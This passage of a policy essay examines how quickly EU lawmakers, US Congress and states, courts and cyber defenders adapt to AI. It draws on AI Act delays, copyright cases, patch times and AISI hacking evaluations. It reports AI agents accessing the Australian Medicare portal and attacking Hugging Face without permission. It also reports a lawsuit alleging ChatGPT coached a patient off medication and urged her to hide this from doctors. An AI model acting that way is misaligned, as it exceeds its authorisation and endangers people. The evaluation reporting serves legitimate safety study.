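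The committee's secretariat explained the delay to national governments in a presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The standards are complex and the first of their kind. People from more than 20 countries have to agree on them, including representatives of companies, consumers and campaign groups. Strong interest in AI also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard, which suggests that adding people can slow this kind of work down, at least at first.

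In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip the final formal vote if the public consultation went well. According to the law firm CMS (2025), several committee members objected that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The process could go faster only by giving up some of the agreement that makes companies and governments accept the standards.

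Other bodies were late too. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Commission published a draft on 19 May, and that on 20 July it adopted final guidelines on a separate set of duties about telling people when they are dealing with AI. Companies then had 13 days before those duties applied. Member states were also slow to set up the national authorities that will enforce the Act and to approve the organisations that will assess high-risk products.

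The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties, citing the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. Lawmakers judged that these delays could raise compliance costs so much that the original timetable was no longer justified. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products moved by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

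The delay will affect some systems even after those dates. The high-risk duties generally do not cover a system that was on the market before they applied, unless its design changes significantly. Once a company has sold a single unit, it can go on selling the same model without meeting them. The extra sixteen months therefore give companies more time to release products that may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, but their providers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

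### A start date tied to readiness

The Commission had originally suggested something closer to a pacing rule. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November, the Commission would decide when companies had enough support to comply. The duties would start six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for products. If the decision came too late, they would start anyway on a backstop date. With *D* as the date of the decision, the rule was:

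- Stand-alone systems: the earlier of *D* + 6 months and 2 December 2027.
- AI in regulated products: the earlier of *D* + 12 months and 2 August 2028.

Parliament and the Council dropped the decision date, *D*, and kept the backstops. Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started earlier than under the final law, but never later. If the remaining standards had arrived in time for a decision on 31 December 2026, the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems from the end of June 2027 and to products from the end of December 2027. Those dates are five and seven months earlier than the ones the EU adopted.

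Fixed dates still have advantages. Companies can plan around them, and delaying the standards does not automatically delay the duties. Under the Commission's version, a company that disliked the duties could have postponed them by slowing the work of a committee on which its own industry sits. The official record contains no evidence that companies did this, and the backstops limited how much they could have gained. Fixed dates don't entirely remove the temptation, though. Lawmakers have already moved the dates once because the standards were late, and companies may expect them to do so again.

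The Commission's version resembles the weakest-link rule, because the start date would normally have waited for the slowest of several bodies. It was a little more flexible, since the Commission could have accepted guidelines or its own specifications in place of missing standards. In April 2025, a spokesman told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider such "temporary alternative solutions". For general-purpose models, the Commission went further and relied on a code of practice. The duties for these models started on time, although the Commission had still not requested standards for them by October 2026.

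Both versions delay the safeguards but not the technology. A pacing rule would have kept high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready, whereas the EU lets companies sell the systems and suspends the duties. Under a pacing rule, companies would lose sales while the standards were late, so they would press for them to be finished. Under the EU's approach, the delay harms people whom a badly tested system turns down for a job or a loan. These people take no part in the Commission's meetings and are unlikely to know that the standards exist.

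People still have some protection in the meantime from data protection law, existing product safety rules and the Act's outright bans. The delay also saves money. The Commission expected its whole package of changes to save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, but it carried out no impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical. Even a true pacing rule built on these duties would have limited only particular uses of AI, since none of the duties restricts how capable a new model may be.

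Lawmakers moved much faster on another part of the same regulation, a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not include a ban. Spain proposed one during the negotiations, and Belgium, in comments circulated by the Council of the European Union, supported the aim but asked that it not delay the rest of the regulation. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's proposal. Companies did not need a European standard to know what it forbids, although they may still argue about which safeguards are adequate.

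### The American record

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, the most capable models. Congress has passed narrower provisions, such as those in its defence act for 2026 on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

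*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) follows one package through the House of Representatives. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft covering everything from research funding to teacher training. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills cleared the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, the part that deals with the most powerful models, went to another committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on it in November.

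Politics was a larger obstacle than the volume of work. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Even so, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

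*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were under consideration by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only the SAFE draft had sponsors from both parties. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

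The new Democratic majorities are too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump might not veto every bill. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would in effect put his administration's current practice into law. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for agreement but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

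States have moved faster. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

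| Law | Introduced | Signed or adopted | Takes effect | Introduction to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

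The twelve-month figure makes California look slightly faster than it was. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill, the state took 23 months. The states also had two advantages that don't come from their legislators working faster than members of Congress. First, their laws are much lighter than the AI Act. A company can publish a safety plan without waiting for a committee to define what a good one contains, so these laws largely avoid the stage at which the EU's high-risk duties stalled. Second, California and New York each had one party in control of both chambers and the governor's office.

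### Capacity or choice

Congress can pass a major law in weeks when it wants to. The president signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on rescuing the financial system, became law 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Congress enacted it only 13 days after receiving the Treasury's three-page proposal, even though the House rejected the bill in one vote during that time.

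The EU's record contains a similar contrast. Parliament and the Council took 1,149 days to adopt the AI Act but only 231 to amend it. According to the European Union's official text, Parliament adopted its position on the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties they postponed would have begun. The approaching deadline clearly sped up the amendments. Changing a date is also easier than designing a regime, although the amending regulation did much more than change dates.

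The time a legislature takes to pass a law therefore depends largely on whether the people who can block the bill want it to pass. A bill can pass in two weeks or never. A rule for pacing AI needs a steadier measure. If AI had to wait for Congress to adapt, opponents of AI could stop it by blocking every bill, including good ones. If lawmakers could declare that they had adapted, supporters of faster AI could pass an empty law and make that declaration. In both cases, the time Congress took would mostly reflect who had won the last election rather than how fast Congress is able to act.

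A legislature can treat only a few things as emergencies at once, though, because committee and floor time are scarce. Haste also affects the quality of laws. Congress was unsure enough about the PATRIOT Act to let many of its surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. The most important limit is that both emergency laws followed a disaster that everyone could see. Breaches of computer systems by AI agents in 2026 have so far produced bills and hearings but no comparable statute, which suggests that Congress may not act quickly until something worse happens. That is tolerable when money can repair the harm afterwards, but if the harm is irreversible, even a legislature that acts 18 days later can do little about it.

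Delays in the later stages seem to result more from limited capacity. Nobody voted to delay the European standards, but the work needed scarce expertise and agreement among people with different interests, and the shortcuts had drawbacks. Money would help with some of this. The Commission estimated that supervising more AI systems centrally would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. A parliament can fund the other 38 posts in a single budget, but the new staff still have to be found and trained.

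### Whether delegation removes the limit

Lawmakers can give an agency the power to update the rules, so that they don't have to pass a new statute each time AI capabilities advance. Several provisions of the AI Act do this. For example, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and change the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model faces extra duties. These changes take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission first has to draft the change and consult experts, but the political stage then takes three to six months instead of 38.

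Delegation also explains how Congress acted so quickly in 2008, since the law left most of the design to the Treasury. Members had debated a plan to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, but eleven days after the president signed the law, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead. Congress would have struggled to make that change itself in the time available. But this also meant that its members had voted for a policy they had not discussed much.

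If an agency is slow, delegating work to it only moves the delay from the legislature to the agency. The delays to the AI Act occurred largely among bodies to which lawmakers had delegated work. In the United States, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state AI laws it considered "onerous". National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, written after early May 2026, lists that review among several steps that had stalled, though no legislature stood in the way. The Justice Department, by contrast, took about a month to set up the task force that the same order required, so agencies carrying out the same order can move at very different speeds.

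American agencies also need a statute before they can impose most new duties, and companies can then challenge the agency's rules in court. Delegation therefore helps more with later capability steps than with the first. Most measures in the SAFE draft would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders halting AI activities almost at once, even before standards were finished. Companies would then have to wait for the regulator, the reverse of the EU's arrangement. This power would still depend on the Secretary recognising the danger in time and being willing to act.

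## Courts

Courts can respond to AI without waiting for a new statute, because the law on negligence, defective products and copyright already applies to it. But they can't act until someone who has been harmed, or expects to be, brings a case. Each side then gathers documents and questions witnesses, and a judge or jury decides what happened and who is liable. The loser can appeal. In the United States, a federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region, but courts elsewhere may reach a different view.

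Courts decide a single case much faster than they settle a doctrine, which is a rule that courts across the country apply in the same way. A single judgment helps the people in that case, but everyone else, including a company deciding how carefully to test a product, needs to know the doctrine. The time a doctrine takes to settle is therefore the better measure of how long courts take to adapt.

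### From filing to trial

In the year to 30 June 2026, the median civil case in the federal trial courts ended 6.9 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. For civil cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. About a quarter of pending civil cases were more than three years old.

The median of 6.9 months from filing to disposition is a poor guide to how long AI disputes take, because hardly any cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition* counts only 1,462 trials (0.4%) among the 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025. The median also depends on which cases close. It was 22.5 months in the year to June 2025, when the courts probably cleared many old cases, since the number pending for over three years fell by more than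 half. The time to trial has been steadier, at 33 to 36 months in every year since 2022.

The time a case takes varies greatly by district. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit* gives medians of 18.8 months in eastern Virginia, 29.9 in northern California, 38.4 in the district that includes Manhattan and 73.3 in eastern California. Workload explains some of this. Weighted for difficulty, eastern California has 1,298 new cases per judgeship and eastern Virginia has 529. But the Manhattan district has only 486 and takes about twice as long as eastern Virginia, so more judges would not speed up every court.

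Courts in other countries are not reliably faster. In England and Wales, government figures for 2024 put the mean wait from claim to trial at about a year for small claims and a year and a half for larger ones. Those figures include many simple disputes. In a complex AI case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in January 2023, and the High Court in London gave judgment about 34 months later, in November 2025. That same month, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics, after a case that took only about a year. German courts require parties to exchange far fewer documents before trial.

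### From one case to a doctrine

In the year to June 2025, the median federal appeal took 9.6 months from notice to decision, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals*. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* shows regional medians of 5.8 to 15.9 months a year later. A case that took the median time at both stages would last about 3.6 years, not counting the trial. If appeals courts in different regions disagree, only the Supreme Court or Congress can settle the question nationally. The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), so appeals court decisions are often final.

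*Google v. Oracle* shows how long a lawsuit can take. Oracle sued in August 2010 because Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, into its Android phone software. A trial judge ruled in 2012 that copyright did not cover the material, and an appeals court reversed him in 2014. In 2016 a jury found that the copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, and in 2018 the appeals court reversed that too. The Supreme Court ruled for Google in April 2021, ten years and eight months after Oracle sued. By then Android had become the world's most widely used phone system. The Court decided only that the copying was fair use and left open whether copyright covered the code.

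The main AI cases are at very different stages:

| Case | Filed | Main rulings | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | Not fair use (February 2025); appeals court agrees (September 2026) | Returning to the trial court for remaining issues and damages |
| *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* | December 2023 | None yet on fair use | Judge considering requests to rule without a trial |
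| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Training on books is fair use, but pirated copies need a trial (June 2025) | Settled for $1.5 billion; final approval July 2026 |
| Wan family's suit against OpenAI | October 2026 | None | At its first stage |

The start-up Ross Intelligence used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search tool. The trial judge largely declined to rule without a trial in 2023, then changed course in February 2025, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts. The appeals court agreed with him on 29 September 2026, more than six years after the suit began, in the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI training is fair use. But Ross's tool only found passages in existing judicial opinions. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law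 Review's *Headnote to Self*, and did not decide the question for generative AI, which writes new text.

*Bartz*, a suit by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models, moved much faster. The judge ruled ten months after filing, and the settlement pays about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Because the case settled, no appeals court will review his ruling. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on narrower grounds and warned that such copying would often be illegal. Settlements can pay victims years earlier than judgments, but they leave the legal question unresolved.

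The *New York Times* case may do more to settle the fair use question. OpenAI asked in September 2026 for a ruling on fair use, and the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the company. The case was still pending in November, when twelve Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation for the brief, as Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère* reports.

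Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model, GPT-4o, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after her death and eight months before her parents sued. Any judgment will therefore concern a model that ordinary users can no longer choose. The suit is one of several similar claims, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI in October.

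In the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, American courts have not settled whether training such a system on copyrighted work is lawful. If that release counts as one capability step, the courts' adaptation rate on this question is below 0.25 steps a year, compared with about 0.37 for EU lawmakers. If the courts took as long as they did in *Google v. Oracle*, the rate would be 0.09.

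Courts are faster than these rates suggest, because different judges can consider chatbots, image generators and AI agents at the same time. The rates are calculated as if courts finished one step before starting the next. Slowing AI would reduce the number of unsettled questions, but courts would not answer any of them much sooner.

### AI's effect on the courts' work

AI makes legal documents easier to write, especially for people without lawyers, so it could bring the courts more cases. Federal statistics don't record which filings people wrote with AI. Total filings rose by 18.8% in the year to June 2026, but at least part of that growth has another cause. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026*, which draws on federal court records, found that petitions by detained immigrants had risen by more than 8,500% in a year. Civil filings per judgeship rose from 425 to 530, while the number of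 judgeships stayed at 677. Only Congress can create more, and in December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill to add 66.

Careless use of AI also wastes judges' time. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 cases involving fabricated material by the end of 2025. Opposing lawyers and judges have to search for each invented decision before they can be sure it doesn't exist.

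Expert testimony must rest on methods the judge finds reliable, but a party might avoid that test by submitting an AI system's output without an expert. In August 2025 a federal rules committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence, and it took comments until February 2026. The rule would then need approval from other judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it. On the normal timetable, it would take effect no earlier than December 2027.

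The committee also drafted a rule on deepfakes, realistic recordings or images that people fabricate with AI, but held it back because few disputes about them had reached the courts. Waiting avoids adopting a rule for a problem that may never become serious. But if deepfakes become common, judges may have to rely on older rules for two years or more while a new one goes through the approval process.

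### Deterrence before judgment

The argument for pacing AI to the courts is that people remain exposed to harm until judges work out who must pay for it. But a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful long before a judge rules. If its victims are certain to win, its expected liability as a share of the expected harm is

min(1, *A*/*L*) / (1 + *d*)^*T*,

where *L* is the loss, *A* is the most the company can pay, *d* is the annual rate at which it discounts future costs and *T* is the number of years until it pays.

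Suppose that the company's annual discount rate, *d*, is 10% and that it can cover the whole loss. If it pays after 3.6 years, the median time for a trial and an appeal, its expected liability is 71% of the harm. If it pays after 10.7 years, the length of *Google v. Oracle*, the share is 36%. Cutting the delay from 10.7 years to 3.6 would therefore roughly double the company's incentive to be careful, although judges can also offset delay by adding interest to an award.

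If the loss is $10 trillion and the company can pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is only 5% of the harm, however quickly the court rules. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents when the company's conduct also risked a catastrophe. This would make companies pay for some of the larger risk in advance, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first and on courts adopting a new doctrine.

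The AI cases suggest that the prospect of liability changes some decisions. Ross closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. The Wan complaint points to a difference in OpenAI's public rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. Copyright owners had already brought many lawsuits, which may explain the difference. OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint in court.

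Deterrence has clearly not stopped the conduct in dispute. The news publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At $750 each, the usual statutory minimum, liability for all of them would be $8.1 billion. Yet OpenAI kept developing products that its head of ChatGPT called "largely substitutive", according to a filing by the publishers quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. OpenAI may expect to win, or it may consider the products worth more than the damages.

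Courts can also act before a final judgment by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In March 1979, within days of a request from the US government, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case. A judge could stop a company from publishing the files that let anyone run a dangerous model, but only if someone asked in time, because the files could not be recalled once published.

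An injunction before trial is harder to get when the law is unsettled, because the party asking for it must normally show that it is likely to win. In March 2025 a California judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics while music publishers' lawsuit against the company continued, partly because it was unsettled whether such training was fair use.

### Where slow courts should affect the pace

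Slow courts are a weak reason to slow AI when money can repair the harm and the company can pay. A publisher that wins its lawsuit in 2030 can recover much of what it lost, if it survives until then. In the harm model, the *c*ᵢ for courts is small in such cases. Following the weakest-link rule would then give up years of benefits to avoid a loss that damages could cover.

Injuries and deaths deserve more weight, because money cannot reverse them and other people may use the same product while the first lawsuit continues. This is a reason to hold back chatbots for uses such as medical advice until companies have shown the chatbots are safe. It is a weaker reason to slow AI research as a whole. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help. If that is true, delaying them could have left people relying for longer on GPT-4o, which is worse at this.

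Where the danger is a catastrophe, the speed of the courts should have almost no influence on the pace of transformative AI. No company could pay for the damage, and a judgment after three years would protect people little better than one after ten. An injunction might help, but only after someone else had found the danger. Protection has to come from institutions that can detect and stop an attack or accident before it does damage.

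Courts have the strongest claim to set the pace when AI threatens their ability to establish facts. A convincing fake recording could send an innocent person to prison, and judges and their evidence rules are the main protection against that. If such fakes appeared in many trials before courts could reliably test for them, there would be a good case for delaying the release of better tools for making them. Slowing other kinds of AI would not protect defendants from fake evidence.

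## Security agencies and cyber and biological defence

Security agencies are the main candidate under the gravest-risk rule, because an attack on a power grid or the release of a virus can kill people before any court or legislature responds. In cyber security, they include Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Biological defence has no single equivalent, and public health agencies, vaccine makers and companies that make DNA to order share the work.

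These agencies depend on others to do most of the defending. CISA can warn a hospital about a flaw in its software, but the hospital's own staff have to install the update. The adaptation time that matters therefore runs until likely targets are safe again, which can take much longer than publishing a warning.

### How long defenders take

When AI makes a new kind of attack possible, defenders must learn of it, find the systems it exposes, fix them and confirm that the fixes worked.

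Learning of an attack can take months. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into computer systems without permission. An OpenAI agent accessed the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Detection was much quicker in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. These delays may be longer when a human attacker is trying to hide.

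Security teams around the world rely on the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to find exposed systems. Each publicly reported software flaw gets a number, called a CVE. NIST's analysts then add details such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects, so that security software can match flaws to machines automatically.

The analysts who work on NIST's National Vulnerability Database have fallen far behind. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST let the analysts' contract lapse in February 2024, despite two years' notice, and lacked adequate staff until late November (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that the backlog grew from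 about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

Poor management was only part of the problem, because submissions also grew faster than NIST could process them. According to NIST (2026), analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began giving priority to those that attackers are known to be using and those in critical or federal government software. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," a NIST computer scientist told a conference that month, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported.

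The auditors projected in May that the year's total would surpass 60,000. By 18 November it had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At their 2025 rate, the analysts could process about 42% of that number in a year. Some savings would be easy, though. The auditors found that NIST recalculated the severity scores already included in nearly 80% of submissions, and that CISA was paying the same contractor for much of the same work. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

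Fixing a flaw typically takes weeks. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025 the median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. A 2021 CISA directive normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix newly identified flaws on the list, but it does not bind hospitals or private companies.

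Confirming the fixes is the hardest stage to time, because some machines never get them. In data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, 35% of affected installations were still open to attack four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, up from 27% a year earlier (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). About 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near term.

In the Qualys data, defenders' median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at 9 days. (This is shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts single installations and Verizon counts whole organisations.) But the number of installations with a listed flaw rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that no extra spending on staff or tools can close the gap and that companies need to automate repairs. Qualys sells products for that purpose, so the conclusion deserves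 some caution, but the workload has clearly grown.

Building new defences takes longer than patching. American security agencies must get new experts cleared to see secret material, and a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average around the start of 2025. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building a national cyber defence system that uses AI, which may take five years according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

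### The attacker's clock

Attackers are already quicker than the defenders' 43 days. Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, that average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, which means that attacks now begin, on average, before the patch is released. The average covers only flaws that attackers have used, which are a minority of all flaws. But when an attack comes before the patch, even instant patching can only limit the damage.

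AI does not explain most of this gap. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes. By then, attacks through software flaws had already risen from 20% to 31% of the breaches whose starting point Verizon knew. Defenders would therefore still be behind if AI progress stopped tomorrow, and slower progress could only slow the gap's growth.

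The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how quickly AI is getting better at hacking. Its researchers estimate how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks how this length has grown for the best models. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months.

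Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks longer than eight hours, so the test could no longer measure its limit. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

The institute also has models attack simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version was also the first model to finish a different simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3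 of 10 attempts.

Nobody was defending these networks and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-run bank. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is based on few long tasks and few models, although leaving out any one model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI limited how much text the models could process in the timed tasks, so the figures probably understate what they can do.

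If each doubling in task length counts as a capability step, AI was advancing at hacking by about 2.6 steps a year even before Mythos Preview. Suppose defenders need 12 months to adjust to a step and can't start on the next until they finish. Their adaptation rate is then one step a year, and the gravest-risk rule would slow AI's progress at hacking to one doubling a year. But a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, so the choice of step is debatable. The rule also ignores the delay before most attackers get a new capability.

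### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a few companies first have a model with a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can run an equivalent. The first such model is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have a chance to prepare.

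Toner recommends using this time well instead of trying to permanently stop dangerous abilities from spreading. She compares AI to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would first watch a few enrichment plants and eventually anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

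AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of leading closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Attacks also get cheaper as abilities spread. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got equally far.

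A defence that takes longer to put in place than the buffer lasts will be late by the difference. With a buffer of 4 to 7 months, a defence that takes 12 months will be 5 to 8 months late unless work starts that long before the capability appears. This is why Toner wants better forecasts as well as slower release. As an example of such foresight, Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies that invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

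The buffer for any particular ability could be longer or shorter than 4 to 7 months. It would be shorter if criminals stole a closed model or got around its safeguards, and it may be longer for the most advanced hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at turning flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. AISI had already warned that its estimate might not apply to a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

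Slowing the frontier would lengthen the buffer only if open-weight developers slowed down too. Suppose that they trail by a fixed amount of capability, *g* doublings, and that each doubling takes *T* months. The buffer is then

*B* = *g* × *T*.

With *T* at 4.7 months and *B* at 4 to 7 months, *g* is between 0.9 and 1.5. AISI's earlier estimates, a doubling time of 8 months and a gap of 6 to 10 months, put *g* between 0.8 and 1.3. The gap in capability may therefore have stayed at roughly one doubling while the gap in time shrank. The two sets of estimates cover overlapping periods and are too rough to be sure. If the pattern holds, a 12-month buffer requires a doubling time of 8 to 14 months, which means slowing AI's progress at hacking to between a third and three-fifths of its pace before Mythos Preview.

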